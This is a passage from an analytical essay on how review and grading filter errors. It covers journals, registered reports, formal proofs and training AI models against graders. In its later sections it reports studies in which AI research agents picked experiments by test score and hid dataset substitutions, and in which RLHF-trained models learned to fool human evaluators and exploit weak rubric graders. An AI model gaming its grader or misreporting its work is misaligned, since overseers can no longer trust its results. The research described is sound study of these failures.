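The figure of 40 in 41 isn't a fraud rate. Miyakawa had picked the manuscripts because he distrusted them, and he also asked for exact p-values and corrections for multiple tests, which may have deterred some authors. Others may have preferred a less demanding journal. At least 14 of the 40 papers later appeared elsewhere. For 12 of these, the new journal required or recommended sharing data with readers on request, so Miyakawa's team asked for it. Ten authors didn't reply, one declined, and one sent data for one sample per condition instead of six.

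His requests also can't show what was wrong with the 139 manuscripts he didn't query. A manuscript with invented but modest effects and realistic error bars would have been among them.

*Anaesthesia* later asked almost everyone for their data. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that over nine months the journal requested patient records and statistical code for trials it sent to reviewers, and 59 of 68 groups of authors supplied the records. That is a far better response than Miyakawa got, probably mostly because the journal wasn't selecting for suspicious results. For six trials, the authors then reported errors in their own manuscripts that nobody had pointed out, because knowing that someone might look had made them check.

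Bramley did not have the resources to check whether the data reproduced the results, and only 24 groups clearly supplied usable code. The main drawback of this remedy is the work it creates. Authors can send a spreadsheet in minutes, but somebody then has to analyse it. If a journal collects data without analysing them, the requirement deters authors only until they realise nobody is checking. Raw data also don't reveal convincingly fabricated patients or analyses that were left out.

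### Reviewing a study before it has results

Registered reports deal with dropped analyses by moving the main decision to a point where there is nothing to select. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The authors submit the question, the hypotheses, the method and the planned analysis, before they have collected the data.
2. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the study could answer it. They can still get a faulty design changed, which is impossible in ordinary review.
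3. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. This is called in-principle acceptance.
4. The authors run the study and add the results and a discussion. They may include unplanned analyses but must label them.
5. Reviewers check the finished paper against the plan. They may object to departures from it or to conclusions that don't follow, but not to a null result.

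Registering a trial in a public registry is a much weaker commitment. Bramley and colleagues found that 93% of the 209 trials they examined were in a registry, but only 5% had registered an analysis plan that matched the paper and was detailed enough to compare with it. In the rest, the researchers could have chosen their analysis after seeing the data without contradicting anything they had registered.

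In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared all 71 registered reports they could find in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that said they tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Registered reports may also have fewer positive results because authors choose different hypotheses for them. A format that guarantees publication is more useful to someone who expects a null result than to someone confident of a positive one. Many of the registered reports also repeated earlier studies, often because somebody doubted them. However, even among those that tested new ideas, only half of the results were positive.

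Suppose that ordinary psychology papers test hypotheses just as likely to be true as the registered ones, so that 44 of every 100 honest tests come out positive and 56 don't. For unpublished null results alone to explain why 96% of published results are positive, about 54 of those 56 would have to go unpublished. That seems too many, even given how often researchers don't write up null results. So either ordinary papers test safer hypotheses or authors turn many null results into positive ones, by p-hacking or by changing the hypothesis afterwards, and probably both happen. Scheel and colleagues' comparison can't separate these explanations, because authors chose the format themselves.

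Registered reports delay authors, who have to wait for reviewers before starting. The format suits research that tests a definite prediction much better than research that explores a dataset. It also doesn't prevent fabrication, since an author can invent data that fit the plan, or run the study first and write the "plan" afterwards. The incentive to do either is weaker, though, when the journal will publish a null result anyway.

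### Logs and code from AI research systems

An AI system that works entirely on a computer can record nearly everything it does, which a laboratory can't. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan machine learning experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper. They gave the systems an invented task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the answers couldn't have been in either system's training data. They then looked for four faults.

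One problem was poor choice of benchmarks, the datasets on which researchers compare methods. Each system had to choose four out of 20. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly across five levels of difficulty until the researchers showed it the best previous score on each benchmark. The share of its choices from the easiest level then rose from 18% to 47%.

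Another was data leakage, which happens when information from the test examples gets into training and makes a method look better than it is. The researchers checked for it by mislabelling 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method without leakage should have scored at most about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs after replacing the supplied dataset with a smaller or invented one. Papers by both systems sometimes did not mention such a substitution.

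They found no sign of metric misuse, in which a system reports whichever measure of success makes its results look best. The choices of measure were arbitrary. When the instructions listed one of two equally good measures first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one.

The clearest fault was that the systems chose among experiments after seeing their test results. Machine learning researchers are supposed to compare candidate methods on a separate validation set and use the test set once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system's internal selection step five finished experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 31.5% of the time, down from 82%, and chose the one with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, up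 from 0%. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less. Selecting experiments by test score is much the same as p-hacking, and a reader of the resulting paper would see only one good test score.

To find out what an auditor could detect, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without, and had a language model judge them. The auditor was right 51.4% of the time from the paper alone and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Guessing would give 50%. The table breaks the results down by fault:

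| Fault | Paper alone: catches | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: catches | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after seeing test results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The same model judged the projects with both sets of material, so the auditor's skill can't explain the difference, and the comparison avoids the selection problem in Carlisle's and Miyakawa's figures. It is the most direct evidence in this area that access matters.

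However, the test favours auditors with access to the code and logs. Data leakage was so rare that Luo and colleagues had to plant it by editing both. If they left the paper unchanged, nobody could have detected the leak from the paper alone. The auditor also received rules for finding the particular fault it was looking for, like the researchers whose checklist included opening a trial registry. An auditor without such rules might do much worse.

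False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Half of the projects in the test had the fault. If only 10% did, an auditor with the same average detection and false-alarm rates would correctly flag 78 of every 1,000 projects and wrongly flag 270. A person would have to read the logs of all 348. The model was a small, fast one from 2025, and a current model would probably do better. But Luo and colleagues warn that their approach may miss faults that don't show up in a system's logs.

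Reviewers who have the files may also fail to use them well. In one trial reported in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an auditor raised a concern about 9 of 110 defective pieces of work and named the real fault in only five to seven, depending on how two human raters' judgements were combined. The paper recommends running the code or computing over the data, and treating a model's reading as a supplement. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and some of their comments are more encouraging. One scientist credited an AI reviewer with finding a computational bias in the code that nobody could have found from the manuscript. Such comments show that AI reviewers can make good use of the files, but not how often they do.

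A system's records are more useful if others can check them. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and recorded which output file each of 1.92 million figures came from. This was feasible because most of the experiments used language models small enough for anyone to rerun the code. For research in which people and AI share the decisions, *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a short record, kept during the work, of the choices that AI influenced. Keeping this record would take little effort, but it depends on the researcher including the embarrassing choices.

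### Replaying the analyst

Even a complete log may not reveal why an agent chose an analysis. An agent that looked at the data once and tested the most promising group leaves a short and innocent-looking record. But a developer can do something with an agent that no editor can do with an author, which is to wipe its memory and have it start again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct p-values:

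1. The agent analyses the data and reports a result, along with the code that produced it.
2. The researchers reset the agent and give it the same instructions with random subsamples of the data, many times over. Each time, they note whether it chooses the same analysis.
3. They run the original code on every subsample to see where that analysis produces a result at least as favourable as the one the agent reported.
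4. They divide how often the agent chooses the analysis on those favourable subsamples by how often it chooses it overall. This ratio is the selection multiplier, λ.

If the agent ignores the results when choosing, λ is about 1 and the p-value can stand. Otherwise the corrected p-value is, in essence, λ times the original. This follows from Bayes' rule. When there is no real effect, a planned test produces a p-value of *t* or less with probability *t*. Among the occasions on which the agent chose that test, the probability is

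P(p ≤ *t*, given that the agent chose the test) = *t* × P(agent chooses the test, given that p ≤ *t*) / P(agent chooses the test).

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03, and it chooses that analysis on 60% of the favourable subsamples but only 20% of all subsamples. Then λ is 3 and the corrected p-value is 0.09, which is no longer significant.

In simulations with no real effects, the correction lowered the false positive rate to nearly 5%. Gunsilius and colleagues also tried it on data from a famous 1994 study of the minimum wage, asking agents for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was almost twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time, so its result needed no correction.

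With this method, nobody has to understand how the agent searches or believe its account of what it did, but it means paying to run the agent many times. The method also assumes that the person giving the instructions didn't revise them after seeing results, so a researcher who tries ten prompts and keeps the best can still p-hack. And it corrects only for choosing an analysis by its results. Replaying the agent won't reveal that a test would have been misleading even if it had been planned, for example because the two groups differed in some other way.

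### When the checker sees every step

In a computer-checked proof, the checker receives everything relevant to correctness. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps, definitions or a short list of axioms. It rejects the proof if any step fails, regardless of how confident the prose is or how famous the author is.

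A very long proof went through this process in November 2026. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a particular line. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at a line a second without stopping. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that further computer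 checks confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted a few days later.

Conventional refereeing of a proof that long would have been hopeless. With Lean, people need to examine only the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and the axioms it relies on. They also have to trust the checking software, so independent checks are worth running. The statement can still contain errors. If someone defined the zeta function wrongly, so that it had no zeros, Lean would accept a trivial proof of a sentence that looked like the Riemann hypothesis. Such errors are easier to guard against for a famous conjecture, because many people know what the correct statement is, and Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, includes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. For a new theorem with unfamiliar definitions, an expert has to judge whether the formal statement means what the author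 claims, and could get it wrong.

Formalising a proof used to take specialists months or years, and AI has made it far less work. The greater limitation of formal checking is that most research doesn't consist of proofs. A checker could confirm that a trial's statistics follow from its patient data, but not that the patients exist.

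## How repeated selection changes which errors survive

Few kinds of research can be checked by a proof checker, so most rely on judges, who notice some kinds of error far more often than others. Which errors survive also depends on how many judges there are, how often an author can resubmit, and whether authors change their work in response to the verdicts.

### Filtering by several reviewers

Suppose 100 papers each have a visible error that any one reviewer has a 60% chance of catching, and another 100 each have a hidden error that any one reviewer has a 10% chance of catching. These numbers are illustrative, but the gap is plausible, since reviewers of medical trials caught some omissions four times as often as others.

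Three reviewers read each paper independently, and any of them can block it. A visible error gets past all three with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, and a hidden one with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. The journal accepts about 6 papers with visible errors and 73 with hidden ones. Hidden errors therefore rise from half of the errors submitted to 92% of those accepted.

| Reviewers | Visible errors accepted | Hidden errors accepted | Total | Hidden share |
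|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 90 | 130 | 69% |
| Three, independent | 6 | 73 | 79 | 92% |
| Three, independent, each catching 80% of visible errors | 1 | 73 | 74 | 99% |
| Three who catch exactly the same errors | 40 | 90 | 130 | 69% |

In the first three rows, as review gets better, the total number of accepted errors falls, but the share of them that are hidden rises. The authors submitted the same 200 papers every time, so they hadn't learned to hide their mistakes, though somebody who looked only at published papers might conclude that they had. To show that authors have adapted, we need to know what they submitted, or at least whether the number of hidden errors rose, not just their share.

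### Reviewers who miss the same errors

In the last row, the second and third reviewers catch no errors that the first one missed. Hard-to-see errors make up a smaller share of the surviving errors than with independent reviewers, but only because more visible errors get through.

Real panels fall somewhere in between. A common measure is the effective number of independent judges,

n_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

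where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, ten judges count as ten, and if φ is 1, they count as one.

Human reviewers mostly notice different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*) split the reviews from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment into separate claims. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that further reviewers from the same pool would eventually raise. Only 34% of the claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews of the same paper. Another reviewer therefore usually brings new criticisms, though a language model classified 18% of the concrete ones as clearly refuted by the paper. The 6% estimate leaves out errors that nobody in the pool would raise, which are the blind spots that matter most here.

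Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a shared checklist learned from past reviews. In simulations with AI reviewers, the checklist reduced the error in a three-reviewer committee's score by 58% on NeurIPS papers and by 21% on papers from ICLR, another large machine learning conference. But they define error as distance from the average score that all eligible reviewers would give without help, so a blind spot shared by the whole pool doesn't count as error.

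AI judges' errors overlap much more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Some items were ambiguous enough to divide the human annotators, but Kohli found that difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall.

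Choosing more varied judges may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten openly available models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

*APRES* (2026), which describes an AI system for revising and evaluating papers, counts it as a strength that committees of AI reviewers agree with one another more than human committees do. But committees can agree and still be wrong. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) argue that if errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be better, because no particular type of paper loses out every time. The same reasoning applies to false acceptances, since an author can rely on a mistake only if every reviewer makes it.

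### Trying again

If a paper has the same chance *q* of acceptance on every attempt, and the decisions are independent, its chance of acceptance within *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

In the example, a paper with a visible error has a *q* of 6.4% with three independent reviewers, so it has a 28% chance of being accepted within five attempts. A paper with a hidden error is almost certain to be accepted. If every author resubmitted an unchanged paper up to five times, journals would accept about 28 papers with visible errors and 100 with hidden ones. The hidden share of accepted errors would fall from 92% to 78%. Resubmitting unchanged papers gradually undoes the filtering, because every paper is eventually accepted with enough attempts.

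The NeurIPS experiments give a rough idea of how much a second attempt helps. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the 2014 conference and sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after allowing for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions particular to one reviewer.

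In the larger 2021 experiment, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, two committees accepted an average of 22.7% of 882 papers, and at least one committee accepted 302 of them (34%). If the two decisions had been independent, that share would have been about 40%. It was lower because papers differ in quality, and those rejected the first time are weaker on average. A paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance with the other, so a second attempt was about two thirds as likely to succeed as the first.

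Most of this noise probably has little to do with catching errors. The committees split on 203 papers, but of the papers that one committee had accepted, the organisers rejected only four for a fatal flaw. When they asked the people who had overseen the split papers, 48% of the responses were that the paper was borderline, with no real disagreement. Some did report that one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a second attempt improves a paper's chance of acceptance, but they only weakly indicate the size of that effect for papers that are wrong.

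Decisions don't seem to have become much noisier since then. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers at ICLR between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The statistical model behind this estimate somewhat underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment.

Many rejected authors try again. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that at least 427 had appeared in other venues. Some authors make several attempts at once. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) describes pairs of papers that share an author and offer slightly different solutions to the same problem without comparing them, which leaves reviewers to choose between them.

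Editors at a new journal usually don't know what the last journal decided, and they can even fail to recognize papers their own journal has published. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an older experiment in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had printed them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine papers went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

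*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models how resubmission affects a conference's standards. In their simplest model, authors know how good their papers are and keep submitting any paper for which acceptance is worth the wait. If a conference sets its acceptance threshold at the quality it wants, it ends up accepting weaker papers, because they eventually draw generous reviewers. It has to set a higher threshold and reject good papers several times before accepting them. Making reviews more accurate helped more than adding reviews, and using more than three per paper rarely improved the outcome. Keeping records of past reviews mainly reduced reviewers' workload.

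### What authors change between attempts

Authors seldom resubmit a paper unchanged. In the earlier example, three independent reviewers each had a 60% chance of catching a visible error. If each rejected paper gets one more attempt, its author can leave the error alone, repair it, or conceal it so that the next reviewers each have only a 10% chance of catching it.

| What rejected authors do | Visible errors accepted | Hidden errors accepted | Total | Hidden share |
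|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resubmit unchanged | 12 | 93 | 105 | 88% |
| Repair the error | 6 | 73 | 79 | 92% |
| Conceal visible errors and leave hidden ones | 6 | 161 | 167 | 96% |

The best and worst responses produce nearly the same mix of errors. But concealment, the worst response and the only one that is a harmful adaptation, leaves more than twice as many errors in print as the best.

Whether concealment spreads depends on how much work it saves. Suppose that sound papers always pass. Papers with a hidden error pass 73% of the time, so writing them gets more papers accepted for the same work only if each takes less than 73% of the work of a sound one. A paper with a visible error would have to take less than 6.4% of the work. If honest work takes no more effort than flawed work, selection favours honest work, even when reviewers miss most hidden errors.

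### Bad methods without bad intentions

Careless work is often cheaper, and it can spread even if nobody is trying to fool reviewers. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each has a level of effort *e* between 1 and 100, which represents how much care it takes to avoid false positives. Its false-positive rate is

α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*),

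where *W* is its chance of detecting a real effect. Effort takes time, so in each round a lab starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

The labs start with *W* at 0.8 and effort at 75. The formulas give the following comparison with a lab that makes the least possible effort:

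| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in a round | 62.5% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Papers published in 100 rounds | 8 | 68 |
| Published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless lab publishes nearly nine times as much, mainly because many more of its studies come out positive. After each round, an old lab closes and a successful one founds a new lab, which copies its methods with small random changes. When *W* stayed fixed and effort could change, average effort fell and false findings multiplied, even though no lab ever decided to lower its standards.

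Smaldino and McElreath then made a lab lose 100 times what it had gained from a paper if the result failed to replicate. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort fell to its minimum, though more slowly. Careful labs could do better on average, but a few careless labs avoided failed replications by luck, and those labs published the most and had the most descendants.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent reconstruction of the model from its written description, which reproduced every result except one. In the reconstruction, when labs could also change how often they replicated earlier work, nearly all of them switched to replication for a while, because careless replications were easy to publish. A coding error in the original program had prevented this. Effort still collapsed, and Smaldino and McElreath's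 2023 correction leaves their conclusions unchanged. The error had gone uncorrected for seven years, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that a simple code review would have caught it.

The model shows only that bad methods can spread this way. For evidence from real research, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this didn't improve over the decades. That fits a system that doesn't reward rigour, but the model predicts decline, and the data show no change. Real careers also depend on more than the number of publications. A follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, tried a weaker form of selection that gave less productive labs a better chance of being copied, and the spread of bad methods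 was only slightly less dramatic.

### When reviewers adapt too

The journals in that simulation never change their rule, but in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), authors and reviewers respond to each other. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented work, designed to do well in review, and exploratory work, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on signals of merit that take little effort to judge, such as presentation. Each group gradually shifts towards whichever choice currently benefits it more.

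Acceptance is worth 1 point. Acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1 and exploratory work 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and proxy reviewers do the reverse. If everyone reviews carefully, exploratory work earns 0.45 and acceptance-oriented work 0.35. If everyone uses proxies, they earn 0.25 and 0.55. The advantage of acceptance-oriented work is therefore

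−0.1 + 0.4*y*,

where *y* is the share of reviews that use proxies. It becomes positive once *y* passes 25%.

For reviewers, the advantage of using proxies is −0.2 + 0.4*x*, where *x* is the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work. The model assumes that such work adds to the reviewing load, which makes shortcuts more tempting. Reviewers gain from using proxies once *x* passes 50%.

The result is two stable outcomes. Either everyone does exploratory work and reviews carefully, or everyone does acceptance-oriented work and uses proxies. Which one occurs depends on the starting point and how quickly each group adjusts. Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both outcomes, so a count of publications wouldn't reveal the difference, but the scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the first and 0.39 in the second.

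That loss follows from the assumption that an acceptance-oriented paper, once accepted, is worth 0.6 of an exploratory one. When Liu, Wang and colleagues raised that value to 1.2, the proxy outcome became the better one, even though nobody's behaviour had changed. They call their inputs illustrative and did not estimate them from a real conference. The model is more useful for showing why modest reforms can fail. If each side's shortcut makes the other's more rewarding, neither side gains by reforming alone. With these inputs, careful audits were sure to restore good practice only if they covered more than 75% of submissions. A temporary reward for careful reviewing worked only if it lasted long enough for the new habits to continue without it.

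The good outcome can disappear when papers are easy to produce. If acceptance-oriented authors can submit two papers for every exploratory one, their payoff is 0.70, compared with 0.45 for exploratory authors, even when every reviewer is careful. The bad outcome is easier to avoid if the reviewers' workload doesn't depend on what authors do. When Liu, Wang and colleagues removed that link, both starting points they tested led to careful review. A developer can limit how many answers each paid expert grader reads, but a journal that relies on volunteers can limit each reviewer's workload only by finding more reviewers.

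### Journals and training runs

If the precedent holds, training on expert grades will move errors to places the experts don't check. The last column of this table shows how each difference affects that prediction.

| | Journals | Training runs | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | A few per paper | Thousands or more per run | Strengthens |
| Speed of feedback | Weeks or months | Often seconds, if a model does the grading | Strengthens |
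| Memory | Authors remember verdicts, but journals rarely share them | Training stores lessons in the model, and the developer can keep every answer and grade | Mixed |
| Punishment | Retraction or dismissal, seldom and late | A lower reward, usually only for errors the grader catches | Mostly strengthens |
| Later correction | Slow, and the author may keep the career benefits | The developer can regrade old answers and retrain the model | Weakens, if someone finds the error |
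| Intent | Some authors deceive deliberately | None needed, but the model may have to find a trick by chance | Mixed |

The number of attempts probably matters most. If one answer in a thousand fools the grader, an author with five attempts has a 0.5% chance of finding one, while a training run that tries 10,000 is almost certain to. Training then makes similar answers more common. Authors also hold back some papers they expect to fail. Bergstrom and Gross (2026) point out in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* that an author's choice of journal partly reveals how good the author thinks the paper is. A model in training has no such choice, because each answer it produces for grading gets a grade.

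An author usually faces new reviewers at each journal, so repeating an error helps only if many reviewers miss it. A reward model, however, stays the same for long stretches of training, so the model it grades can exploit a quirk that no other judge shares. Using several reward models should help, but the studies of AI judges suggest that they will share many errors.

Smaldino and McElreath's labs show that selection can work without intent, but intent lets a person plan a deception. A fraudster such as Stapel could plan an invented dataset from start to finish, knowing that reviewers wouldn't ask for the questionnaires. A model that learns purely by trial and error has to stumble on a deception before training can reinforce it, so rare and elaborate deceptions are less likely. This protection is weaker for a model that already knows a lot about how people grade answers.

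Punishment could work much better in training than in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. In the simulation, the most successful labs spread their methods, so one careless lab that escaped detection could outweigh many that were caught. Ordinary reinforcement learning responds to the average reward instead. If fooling the grader gains 1 point and later exposure loses 100, exposing slightly more than 1% of the errors is enough to make their average reward negative. Training only on the highest-scoring answers is closer to the simulation, because lucky escapes count for more. Under either method, the penalty doesn't lower the reward for errors that the later checks also miss, so those errors become more rewarding relative to the ones the checks can find.

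## What happens when models are trained against a grader

A training experiment can show things that a journal's records can't. Researchers can keep a copy of the model from before training, give both versions the same questions, and count all the wrong answers, including the ones the grader approved. This lets them see how the model's answers change, as well as which ones the grader approves.

### Approval without correctness

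Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most often cited experiment of this kind, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general method behind InstructGPT. The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

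For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

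People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. For programming, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | False acceptances before training | False acceptances after training |
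|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. False acceptances rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. These figures cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

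After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they usually failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on tests and less on reading the code. Evaluators often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, for example by reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these mistakes. In one example, only the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests, although it passed just 27% of the official tests and the earlier model's program passed 58%.

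Adaptation should produce this pattern, with fewer of the errors that judges look for and more of the others. However, Wen and colleagues based their description on examples and evaluators' explanations, and did not count errors by type. They also didn't test whether more skilled evaluators would have done better.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They report that in the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward correct answers only by how plausible they sounded. The model being trained received only about the first tenth of a typical story. When they used GPT-4o to check whether the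 shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, it classified 86–88% as insufficient. In their rerun of the original experiment, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the version that used Chatbot Arena preferences. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read texts that long, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training; in the original setup it had stayed around 50%.

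The repair changed several things at once. When the critics kept the new language model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Restoring the full stories explains most of the gain in accuracy, but something else stopped the decline. The repaired model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and because the critics didn't rerun the human study, nobody knows whether people accept its wrong answers more often than they did before training.

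Wen and colleagues replied that these limits were realistic. They argued that developers without much computing power often cut long inputs, and that people short of time can't check a long source either. They still describe the result as unintended deception.

This reply works better for the reward model than for the model in training. A grader without the story is in much the same position as a peer reviewer without the data, and training against such a grader can teach a model to sound right. But an author can choose to do honest research, whereas a model that can't see the relevant part of the story can't learn to answer correctly and can improve only by becoming more persuasive. The reading results are therefore weak evidence of what a model does when honest work would also earn the reward.

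The programming result is better evidence, because a correct program always earned the reward. But the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on the length of programs may have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, so we don't know how much these limits affected the result.

### Training against a rubric

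More recent experiments use rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical prompts, and another copy on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of rubrics generated by AI. A grader, also a language model, applied the rubric, and the reward was a weighted sum scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

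R = [Σ₊ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ + Σ₋ |*w*ᵢ|(1 − *c*ᵢ)] / Σ |*w*ᵢ|.

As before, *c*ᵢ is 1 if the grader marks criterion *i* as met and 0 otherwise. Σ₊ sums over criteria with positive weights, which describe something desirable, and Σ₋ over those with negative weights, which describe a fault. Every weight in these runs was positive, so *R* was the weighted share of criteria met.

Researchers trained separate copies of a model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the graders against a panel of three more capable models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were not used in training. In a test before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields.

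Every 25 training steps, the researchers gave the model 300 test prompts and looked at the criteria that the grader had only just started to credit. They defined the exploitation rate as the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected:

E = Σ *w*ᵢ*n*ᵢ*j*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ*n*ᵢ.

*n*ᵢ is 1 if the grader credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and *j*ᵢ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

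| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the apparent progress in each interval was false according to the panel. The model still improved overall. Its score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, rose from 21% before training to 29% after 200 steps, then fell to 28% after 450. With the strong grader, it reached 32% and stayed there. Larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also increasingly exploited the weak grader.

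### More errors of the same kinds

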